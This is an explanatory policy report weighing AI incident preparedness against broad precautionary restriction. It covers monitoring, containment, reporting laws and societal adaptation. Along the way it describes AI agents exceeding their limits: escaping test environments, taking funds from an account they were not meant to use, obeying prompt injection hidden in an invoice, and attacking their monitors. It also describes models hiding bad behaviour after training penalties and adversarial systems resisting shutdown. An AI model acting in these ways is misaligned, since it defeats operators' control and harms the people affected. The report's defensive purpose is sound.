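# Preparing to respond to AI incidents or restricting AI in advance: how the two compare under uncertainty

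## Two ways to act before a threat is clear

Artificial intelligence (AI) has already caused some harms, and courts and regulators handle many of them with the tools they use for other products. Other harms are plausible but have not yet been demonstrated. For instance, a model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or it might find flaws in software faster than anyone can repair them. Governments and AI developers have to decide how to respond to these possibilities while the evidence is thin. They can prepare to detect and handle incidents, or they can restrict AI broadly until its developers show that it is safe. Experts divided over much the same choice in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report by the conference's organiser, The Future Society.

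Response capacity means the people, tools, supplies, plans and legal powers, in place before an incident, that allow a government or company to detect, contain and recover from it. A written plan alone does not qualify. According to The Future Society, many organisations have plans they have never tested and staff who never trained on the procedures or have forgotten them. Response capacity differs from doing nothing, although the two can look alike until something goes wrong, since neither stops a developer from releasing a model. Capacity costs money from the start, and the practised teams and working relationships behind it take years to form.

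A broad precautionary restriction is a limit that a government imposes on a whole class of AI training, release or use because it anticipates a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. Its defenders often appeal to the precautionary principle. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan identify three marks of what they call extraordinary intervention: it relies on anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the government's normal procedures. A broad restriction almost inevitably burdens people who are not responsible, because it binds careful people as well as reckless ones. But it does not have to bypass normal procedures, since a parliament can pass a sweeping ban after years of ordinary debate.

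Targeted precaution is a narrower preventive measure against one identified pathway to harm, such as a check on orders for synthetic DNA, which does not restrict AI models. Ordinary rules forbid conduct already known to cause harm, such as fraud. A bill can move from one category towards another. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. That draft would have broadly restricted speech, mostly by people who would never build a bomb. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

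### Where each approach acts

*The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010) sets out the four phases into which disaster managers commonly divide their work: mitigation or prevention, preparation, response and recovery. For AI, it helps to follow the course of an incident instead, from prevention to detection, response and recovery. Preparation is then the earlier work on which the last three stages depend. Detection is a separate stage because a faulty system running on millions of devices can do widespread harm before anyone recognises what is happening.

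Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, involved all four. The levees, pumping stations and canals that should have prevented the flood failed. Detection worked, because forecasters had predicted the disaster. But the warning did little good because too few people and supplies were ready for the response, and television showed crowds of stranded people with no one coming to help. Five years later, Boin and colleagues judged that the city had still not recovered.

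A broad restriction acts in the prevention phase. If it works, the three later phases are unnecessary, but if it fails, it leaves no trained staff or supplies, although it may have given others time to prepare them. Response capacity acts in the three later phases, but somebody has to pay for it in advance, because the ability to bring in extra people and equipment in a crisis depends on earlier spending on resources, training and cooperation between organisations. Both approaches therefore require a commitment before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

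The phases overlap. Monitoring may detect a near-miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one, and the operator can then prevent the incident. Boin and colleagues use "resilience" for the whole range from preventing a bad event, through stopping it from getting worse, to recovering from it. In AI policy the word usually means the ability of a society or system to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Response capacity, well-written software and spare hospital beds all contribute to resilience.

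### Risk and uncertainty

How much a government can sensibly prevent depends on what it knows. Economists use "risk" in a narrow sense to mean that the probabilities are known, as with motor accidents. Suppose that one car in a hundred crashes each year and that a crash costs 5,000 dollars on average. An insurer with 100,000 cars then expects 1,000 claims a year, and if the crashes are independent of one another, the actual number will be within about 60 of that in 19 years out of 20. The insurer can cover its losses by charging 50 dollars a car plus a margin, without knowing which drivers will crash. Knight (1921) wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that known probabilities let a business convert losses into fixed costs in this way.

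A situation is uncertain when its possible outcomes, or their probabilities, are not reliably known. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example. Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, gives the coronavirus pandemic. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, and Kay and his co-author Mervyn King had written that one was bound to come. Yet he thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019, because there is no long series of comparable cases from which to calculate an answer.

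Not every economist accepts the distinction. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. An argument from the philosopher Frank Ramsey supports this view: anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Kay replies that sensible people refuse most bets. That reply works better for a private person than for a government, which has to set a budget for pandemics and AI incidents, and even a budget of zero is a bet. Still, some probabilities have better evidence behind them than others. The insurer's estimate of one in a hundred rests on years of claims, while an official's estimate of one in a hundred for a new kind of AI attack may rest on little more than a guess. A policy that depends on the official's estimate should still be workable if that estimate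 is wrong.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, built a theory of safety on this difficulty in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation with resilience. Anticipation is control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have appeared, and to learn from them. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he describes a government ban on the sale of certain drugs as anticipation, and an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases as a source of resilience. Broad precautionary restriction is a form of anticipation. Response capacity is mostly a form of resilience, though Wildavsky's concept of resilience also includes wealth, competition and general know-how.

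Wildavsky thinks resilience is usually better, mainly because people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur and cannot tell in advance which ones are real. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that guarding against every conceivable danger is expensive. Small organisations cannot afford it, so activity gathers in large ones, which tend to respond slowly and all in the same way. If an unforeseen danger then arrives, society has already spent its reserves and has fewer different responses to try.

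The other half of the argument is that people learn from trial and error. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find and correct the errors. A rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error also prevents this learning. Wildavsky cites the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in harsh, changeable climates absorb extreme weather better than populations in mild ones. The analogy is limited as a guide to policy because an animal population can recover its numbers after many of its members die, while few governments would consider a policy successful if many people died before the population recovered.

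He also argues that wealth makes societies safer because people can use it against whatever danger arrives. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed a great many. The example only partly supports his argument, because rich cities also put up sturdier buildings beforehand, which is anticipation. In a review of the book, Katzman doubts that extra wealth still improves health in countries that are already rich. He notes that Utah was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer.

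Wildavsky allows for anticipation, but he writes that resilience is the inferior strategy only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated." A government must know which danger is coming and when, which measure will stop it and how much of that measure to apply, and it must then carry the measure out. In his 1979 letter, he allows more room for anticipation. He calls the choice a matter of balance, concedes that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, and would guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. He would even have limited nuclear power had it been on course to dominate the energy industry.

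The two statements conflict when a danger is grave but poorly understood, because the lack of knowledge favours resilience while the severity favours anticipation. Katzman suggests anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and a general emergency capacity for unfamiliar ones. Technologies that are both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic remain the hard case. The OECD, in a chapter on systemic threats, favours resilience where a failure is improbable, severe and hard to trace in advance. Baum disagrees in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*. He argues that people who know nothing at all about a threat cannot plan to prevent it or to withstand it, and that they usually know something. He adds that resilience suits superintelligent AI, one of his examples, less well than it suited plague in medieval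 Venice.

Evidence will not quickly settle which approach is better. Boin and colleagues observed that by 2010 Wildavsky's book had won much praise but prompted little empirical work. His preference for resilience is best read as a well-argued default, and anyone who wants to depart from it bears the burden of proof.

### Two invented threats

Two imaginary cases show where that default is strong and where it is weak.

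In the software-flaw threat, a new AI model finds many exploitable flaws in common programs. Criminals use it to steal data from firms and to lock hospitals and local councils out of their computers. The damage is spread over thousands of victims, and most of it can be repaired. Engineers patch the programs, staff restore files from backups, and insurers pay some of the bills. Defenders also learn something from each attack about the next one. Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation are not met, because nobody could have listed the flaws beforehand, but defenders have many chances to learn by trial and error.

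There is precedent for this. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools outdid human experts at finding certain flaws years before language models did, and that defenders made good use of these tools even though anyone could download them. They admit that the early internet years were painful, with teenagers taking down large commercial websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Flaws that can be repaired in principle may still go unrepaired, and a hospital that cannot afford a security team benefits little from the software industry's resilience.

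In the irreversible threat, a harm spreads within days of its first appearance and nobody can undo it. An example is a highly contagious pathogen that someone designed with the help of an AI model. Trial and error is a poor approach here, because the first error may do more harm than all later learning could make up for. Response capacity is still useful, since a team that can act on the first day may save many people whom a team assembled in the second week could not. But all of that capacity must exist beforehand, and recovery efforts cannot help those who have already died. The case for prevention is therefore much stronger, though officials may know as little as before about which model, pathogen or year to worry about. Targeted precaution reduces this problem somewhat. For example, a company that screens DNA orders has to recognise dangerous sequences, but it does not need to predict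 who will order one or when.

Real threats lie between these two, and one kind can turn into the other. Boin and colleagues describe how a glitch in one system spreads to others, noting that the internet runs on electricity and that operators control power grids over the internet. A wave of software attacks that brought down both at once could kill people, even if each flaw was easy to fix.

### From drills to licences

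Most actual proposals also mix preparation and restriction. The table lists seven measures in rough order, from preparation alone at the top to restriction at the bottom. Some are already in force somewhere, and others, such as licensing for AI models, are mainly proposals. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its developer cannot withdraw it.

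| Measure | What it adds for use in an incident | What it limits before any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident drills | Practised staff and tested lines of communication | Nothing |
| Bug bounties (payments for reporting software flaws) | Fewer open flaws, and a working route for reports | Nothing |
| Emergency powers with a fixed trigger | Clear authority and access to resources | Nothing until the trigger, then possibly a great deal |
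| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Little, apart from a record of suspicious orders | Sales of dangerous sequences |
| Mandatory testing before release | Early knowledge of what a model can do | Release, until the tests are complete |
| Export controls on AI chips | Time, if the controls hold | Sales of advanced chips to certain countries |
| Licensing of frontier models, with limits on open-weight release | Little, unless the licence demands it | Development or release without permission |

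Measures at the ends of the order are easier to place than those in the middle. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan count DNA screening as a resilience measure because it helps wherever the danger comes from and imposes no strong controls on AI. But it works by stopping a purchase before harm occurs, which makes it targeted precaution.

Mandatory testing combines both approaches. The developer may not release a model, harmless or dangerous, while the tests run, and defenders can use the results to learn what is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are wary of most restrictions, accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare if officials run them well. Testing is mostly preparation if a bad result only requires the developer to warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but it is close to a licence if a regulator can block the release indefinitely.

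Emergency powers combine preparation and restriction, because a legislature prepares now so that an official can restrict AI later on terms agreed before the crisis. The Future Society recommends combining them more directly, through a law that would bar major developers and deployers from releasing any high-risk AI system to the public until they demonstrate their capacity to respond to incidents.

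## Monitoring and incident response for AI systems

If the law required developers to show that they can respond to incidents, as The Future Society proposes, regulators would need a standard to judge them by. The United States has the beginnings of one. On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. Over the summer, several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal by itself. "Super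 intelligence" (SI) is the current administration's term for AI, whatever a system's level of capability.

### When the AI system is the source

Older guidance on cybersecurity incidents covers attacks on computers and data. The agencies' new term, "control incident", covers problems that start with the AI system itself. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction, breaching limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep it under human control. This applies even if no outsider is harmed. An event that falls short of this is a near-miss if the risk was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

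If a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, a criminal could hide an order in an invoice telling the agent to send him money, and the agent might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Under the agencies' definition, the payment would count as instructed because an adversary gave the order, and the company's system would be the target. The company's security team could then find out how the order got in and block that route.

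An AI system can also cause an incident itself. For example, an agent might find an account empty and, to finish its task, take money from a second account that the company never meant it to use. The response team has no intruder to expel, and other copies of the same model may do the same when they find an account empty. Restarting the agent from a backup also restores the cause of the problem. Investigators cannot rely on the agent's explanation of why it acted.

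The same event can be a control incident for an agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for another firm if the agent breaks into that firm's computers without instruction. Control incidents can also happen without hacking, for example when an agent moves machinery or contacts outsiders without permission. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists further roles for AI, such as writing deceptive messages for an attacker or acting as a decoy for a defender.

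A team that notices a strange payment by an AI agent may not know for hours whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition for leaving out hijacked agents. Ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers those agents, but responders still need a first procedure that works in both cases, such as stopping the agent and cutting off its access to accounts.

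### The ten practices, from preparation to reporting

The first two practices cover preparation. The operator gives each agent access only to the systems and information its task requires, limits its network connections to an approved list, and routes them through a monitored gateway. The operator also builds a way to stop agents quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes, so operators can't safely leave a weakness open in the hope that no agent will notice it.

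For the second practice, which concerns people, the operator decides how to score the severity of an incident, runs drills, opens a channel for outsiders to report problems, and brings in independent auditors. According to the National Law Review's summary of all ten practices, leaders should allow a training run, test or deployment to start only if they find the risk acceptable. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, would add a decision tree for containment that sets out what a company can isolate without halting its own business and the consequences of doing nothing. He writes that teams that respond well had done their governance work before the incident.

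Much of this preparation is prevention, because an agent without access to a system is less likely to damage it. Unlike a broad precautionary restriction, this kind of prevention limits only the operator's own agents, and the operator bears the burden.

Practices 3 and 4 deal with detection. The operator writes down what each agent may do, then watches the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents must have no way to alter the monitors or their logs. The agencies also suggest "canaries", which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, so any contact with one shows that an agent has exceeded its limits. Operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. The TechRadar piece points out that the four things to watch do not include the accounts,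 permissions and access keys through which deployed agents act. It recommends that companies also use the logs of the systems an agent acts on, because the agent does not write those logs.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator should preserve evidence (practice 5) and shut down the affected agents automatically while pausing similar ones (practice 6). The evidence includes the model's trained parameters, the test environment and time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did or tried to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, since a model from the same family might share the faulty model's flaws. The operator should then revoke any passwords or keys the agent obtained, rebuild the compromised systems and remove anything that would let the agent back in.

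Practice 7 covers recovery. Before any agent restarts, the operator rebuilds from verified copies, repairs the flaws that the agent exploited and confirms that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. A useful test is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Incidents during training need extra care because training changes how a model behaves. If a developer's correction penalises only the visible signs of bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The agencies ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

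The last three practices concern reporting. The operator notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including firms that were not its final target. The operator also files any reports the law requires, and can then voluntarily give NIST and the NSA further details, including about near-misses. It informs the public where appropriate.

Governments have their own work to do before, during and after an incident. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). CISA had already rehearsed imaginary incidents with companies by then. In the second exercise of its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together. During an incident,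 a government can connect reports from several victims. SC Media's *One report, many missions* gives the example of one company that notices odd logins, a second that finds malicious software and a third that suffers an outage. Together, their reports may reveal a single campaign, and CISA can warn other companies. Incidents also need to be investigated afterwards, and a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board to examine major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate.

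The ten practices are voluntary and too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent. The National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark, because courts, insurers and business partners will need some way to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably. That would give developers a reason to adopt the practices, but it would help the victims of an incident less. As the TechRadar piece notes, the companies and government offices that agents reached in 2026 were not training or testing agents at the time, so the guidance was not written for them.

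### What the May workshop found missing

On 14 May 2026, five months before the practices appeared, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss how well existing incident response suits AI. It published the results in November as Internal Report 8621, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes as an account of participants' views and the main findings. The report therefore shows where practitioners expect problems, but not how often those problems occur.

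Monitoring was one weak point. Conventional security tools monitor networks, devices and logins, and ExecutiveGov reports that they may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behavior. Workshop participants wanted records of the steps in an agent's reasoning and actions. These records help investigators but can contain customers' private information, a tension that MeriTalk reports participants recognized. A company that deletes the records quickly protects its customers' privacy but may lose evidence.

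Containment is also harder. The usual first step after a break-in is to disconnect the infected machine, but an agent may hold keys to a mail server, a code store and a cloud account, and tasks it has started there can continue afterward. Participants therefore recommended containing an agent by revoking all its permissions. This works only if the company knows which keys each agent holds, and many of the workshop's other recommendations amount to keeping such an inventory.

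An AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident even with the right model and input. They therefore depend on whatever the operator recorded at the time.

Several companies may also hold the records. A hospital might buy an AI assistant from a reseller, which uses a second company's model on a third company's servers. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, the hospital sees the harm, but other companies hold the logs and control any fix. Participants wanted contracts to specify in advance who must notify whom, who may inspect the records and who must preserve them. These terms take little effort to write before an incident and may be impossible to negotiate during one.

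Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The report says traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update its main incident response guide, possibly with one part on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines.

### Tools for a model already in use

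The October practices are mostly about models in training and testing. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the research organisation the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had earlier proposed a framework for models that customers already use. It did so because some catastrophic risks may emerge only after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that this can happen because tests before release miss dangers, or because later improvements, new uses or connections to other software create new ones.

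Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the framework's four stages. In the first, a developer works out how people might misuse the model and chooses triggers, such as an unusual pattern of use, that will start a response. It then monitors the model and ranks any incidents by urgency, carries out the response, and finally repairs the fault and records the lessons. The framework offers five tools for the response:

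- blocking particular users, or admitting only users whom the developer has vetted
- limiting how often anyone can use the model
- switching off particular functions
- forbidding certain applications, such as use in critical infrastructure
- withdrawing the model altogether

A developer can combine these measures. Suppose a hacking group is using a model to attack a power company. The developer first blocks the group's accounts. If it cannot tell which accounts belong to the group, it can temporarily admit only vetted users, limit how much each can do, and switch off the functions that help with hacking. It withdraws the model only if these steps fail.

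The stronger tools also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. A firm that has built its customer service on a model loses that service when the developer withdraws the model. The developer loses revenue and may lose customers to rivals. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the obstacles to using these tools include harm to the company and coordination problems. A company is more likely to use the tools in time if it has decided beforehand who can order a shutdown and has a backup service ready. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found no detailed plan for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies have since revised those policies.

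All five tools depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model, so they fail for open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model's parameters, they can run it on their own machine, where the developer has no account to block and cannot count requests. The developer can publish a safer version, but the user can keep the old one. Companies that host copies for paying customers can still restrict their own services, but anyone with suitable hardware can avoid those companies. Theft of a model's parameters creates the same problem.

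Developers lose most of their power to respond to incidents once they release an open-weight model. The rest of the response depends on others, such as software firms that repair flaws and hospitals that keep backups. Their efforts may be enough for a model that finds repairable software flaws, but are much less likely to be enough for one that could help someone make a pathogen.

### When nobody can simply switch the system off

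Most control incidents should end when the operator stops the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers much worse cases. It uses a definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No such incident has occurred. The paper is a framework for thinking about one, and Gruetzemacher has not tested its measures.

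A government needs a plan to contain an AI system, neutralise it and recover from the damage if regaining control would be extremely costly. Such a plan cannot work if regaining control would be impossible, so any useful preparation has to happen before control is lost. Gruetzemacher wants engineers to find and block the ways a system could escape human control, so that regaining it would be extremely costly rather than impossible. For example, autonomous machines could require hardware-enforced authorisation, and people could keep a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure. He calls this resilience, but measures that stop a system from escaping human control also count as targeted precaution because they act before the harm.

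Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely damaging cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems may react to one another faster than people can intervene, much as automated trading can crash a market, but no system is trying to escape. For accidental cases, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. A circuit-breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

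In an adversarial case, a system works against the people who are trying to stop it. An automatic cut-off with a quick reset is a poor defence here, because the system could wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe steps, each of which officials authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts responses into three classes:

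| Class | What the response disrupts | Example for an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Parts of the wider computing or communications infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres or sections of the network |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutting down power and industrial production |

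A Class 2 response would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future and require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He also sees a benefit in making societies better able to live through a shutdown, since leaders will authorise one more readily if they know people can survive it.

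A contained system may leave dormant copies elsewhere, and if officials restore the networks too soon, the incident will start again. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. He admits that neutralising an adversarial system could be very hard and that the proposed tools are hypothetical.

The framework is most convincing on circuit-breakers, which other industries use and which would meet little political resistance, but it is less convincing where the stakes are highest. Gruetzemacher does not cover detection and verification, yet his choice between a circuit-breaker and an escalation depends on knowing whether a system is hostile. He concedes that officials may be unable to get strong evidence quickly enough for a Class 2 decision. His accidental category also includes a loss of control over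 many years, as institutions come to depend on AI and people lose the skills to do without it. It is hard to see what would trip a circuit-breaker in that case, since there is no sudden event.

### Who must report, and how fast

Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The table gives the main deadlines. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems take effect with the rest of its high-risk rules.

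| Law | Who reports | What they report | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
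| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers of the models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

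The laws also differ over what counts as an incident. According to The Future Society, the EU's "serious incident" causes harm such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incident" covers severe harm that a model causes or enables, and some cases in which a model evades its developer's control. If an agent left its test environment and read a stranger's files but hurt nobody, the operator would have a control incident under the October practices but might not have to report it in California or the EU. The OECD and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, use broader definitions that include hazards or near-harms. Broad definitions give earlier warning but produce more reports of events that turn out not to matter.

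Another federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, may eventually add to these duties. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA, typically within 24 to 72 hours. Tech Policy Press argues that an AI company would also have to report if it knew its model was involved in an attack on such infrastructure. But SC Media noted in September 2026 that CISA was still working on the final rule that would put the law into effect.

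### Reports without a response

The reports these laws require do not stop an incident. An AI agent can do damage in minutes, so even a 24-hour deadline is slow, and a 15-day deadline can help only with investigation and with protecting later victims. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title separately. Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously to learn from one another, and an incident report formally notifies a particular authority, but neither gives anyone the means to contain an incident.

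The Future Society similarly argues that a reporting rule without enforcement only gets incidents documented faster. Many governments have set up AI safety institutes with expert staff but no enforcement power, partly because companies give the institutes early access to models voluntarily and might stop if the institutes had that power. Regulators that can act often lack the expertise to interpret a report. The Future Society wants formal links between the two, so that regulators can draw on an institute's advice without the institute having to enforce rules itself.

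Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents, since disclosure can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. They may hide their worst incidents if reporting is voluntary, or file reports that satisfy the law but contain nothing useful if it is compulsory. Heavy punishment makes concealment more attractive. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near-misses, with legal protection for companies that share safety information with competitors.

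The Future Society's report on the Athens Roundtable finds that many response plans remain untested, which strengthens the objection to relying on them. Aviation and nuclear operators must hold regular exercises, but AI companies generally have no such duty. A company may therefore not learn until an incident which other teams and firms its plan depends on, or whether its emergency contacts answer the phone. The finding comes from a closed discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, who did not audit companies or count untested plans, and The Future Society says the report does not represent a consensus. The finding is still plausible, because a plan takes far less work to write than to practise, and a company can usually give a regulator a written plan without having tested it.

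A better rule would require companies to show how well they respond to incidents. A regulator could watch a drill and record how long the staff took to notice a simulated incident, reach someone with authority and stop the affected agents. The company could then fix the slowest step and repeat the drill. No reporting law in the table would produce this information, because each applies only after something has gone wrong.

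### Whether to require plans before harm occurs

Participants at the Athens Roundtable disagreed about how much governments should require in advance. Some favoured a precautionary approach, in which companies would have to anticipate plausible incidents and plan how to prevent and respond to them before deploying a system. They argued that some harms spread quickly and cannot be undone, so a government that waits for evidence may get it too late. Others favoured a reactive approach, in which response capacity would be built gradually as real incidents show what it needs to cover. They said precautionary requirements can be burdensome and speculative, and that opponents can easily attack them as "overreach".

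This dispute overlaps only partly with the choice between response capacity and broad restriction, because the precautionary side at Athens asked for response plans as well as prevention. The two sides disagreed about whether a company should have to prepare before or after the first serious incident. On that question the precautionary side has the better argument, because practised teams take years to form and a company that waits for an incident will face it without one. The reactive side is right that real incidents will reveal needs that nobody predicted, but a company can revise its plans after each one.

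The reactive side's concern about speculation applies more to long lists of imagined disasters than to drills. The Future Society would require frontier developers to list the plausible types of incident for each of their systems and make the list available to regulators. Wildavsky's warning about anticipation applies here, because a company could spend heavily on describing dangers that never arrive. Drills can help even when a different kind of incident occurs, because staff learn how to reach one another, who may order a shutdown and where the logs are. A modest rule could therefore require developers to practise a few varied scenarios that it specifies, with others added based on voluntary reports of near-misses.

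## Stockpiles and other preparations, and whether they reduce losses

Drills test the company that runs an AI system, but much of the harm from a misused model would fall on other organisations. Hospitals, power companies, software firms and health agencies therefore need their own preparations that work even if the AI company is bankrupt, unhelpful or in another country.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

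Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort these preparations by where they act in the steps that lead to harm. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Governments can act on the first two steps by changing which AI systems exist or who can get them. Adaptation means acting on the later steps while taking the AI and its spread as given.

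Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs. The manufacturer can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise the emails and let only a few employees open the designs, so that the attempt fails (defence). It can keep false designs among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in can't tell which to sell (remedy).

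The table applies this division to the two threats from the start of the report. Most of the software examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and the pathogen examples are measures that health agencies and DNA suppliers already know.

| Type of measure | Software attack on a hospital or power company | Pathogen made with the help of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecuting attackers across borders, spotting intruders early | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
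| Defence | Faster patching, shared warnings | Respirators, cleaner indoor air, pathogen surveillance, vaccination before exposure |
| Remedy | Clean backups, backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Drugs, spare hospital beds, reserve staff |

Adaptation in this sense includes precautions as well as the capacity to respond. DNA screening is a targeted precaution. For the gradual handover of decisions to AI, Bernardi and colleagues suggest rules that limit automation in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy, which would restrict the use of AI in advance. They also suggest human approval of important decisions and audits of the AI's advice.

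Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing in 2020, by one estimate they cite. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability will eventually cover small firms and perhaps private individuals. Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer resilience, but they are more sceptical of restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues want both restrictions and adaptation, and compare adaptation with the sea walls and drought plans that accompany cuts in carbon emissions. They don't claim that any particular measure on their list works, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

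### What the preparations consist of

Respirators are tight-fitting masks that filter air, and they work against any airborne germ, including unknown ones. Vaccines and most drugs work only against particular germs, and nobody can stock a vaccine for one that does not yet exist. A government can still pay for factories that can switch between vaccines, buy vials and syringes, and agree on clinical trial designs in advance. Pathogen surveillance can help these efforts start earlier. Laboratories test sewage or samples from patients and travellers for genetic sequences that are new or spreading quickly.

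A clean backup is a copy of a computer system that an attacker on the main network can't reach or alter. Attackers may stay hidden for weeks before they lock the files, so a hospital needs copies from several dates, including one from before the break-in, and practice in restoring them. Delay in installing a software repair after its release is dangerous because attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. An organisation can patch faster by keeping a list of the software it runs, testing repairs on a spare system and deciding beforehand who may interrupt a service to install them.

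Reserve staff are people such as retired nurses or contracted engineers who have agreed to help in an emergency. They need current licences, recent training and access to the buildings or systems where they will work. A reserve is smaller than it looks if several hospitals have signed up the same nurses.

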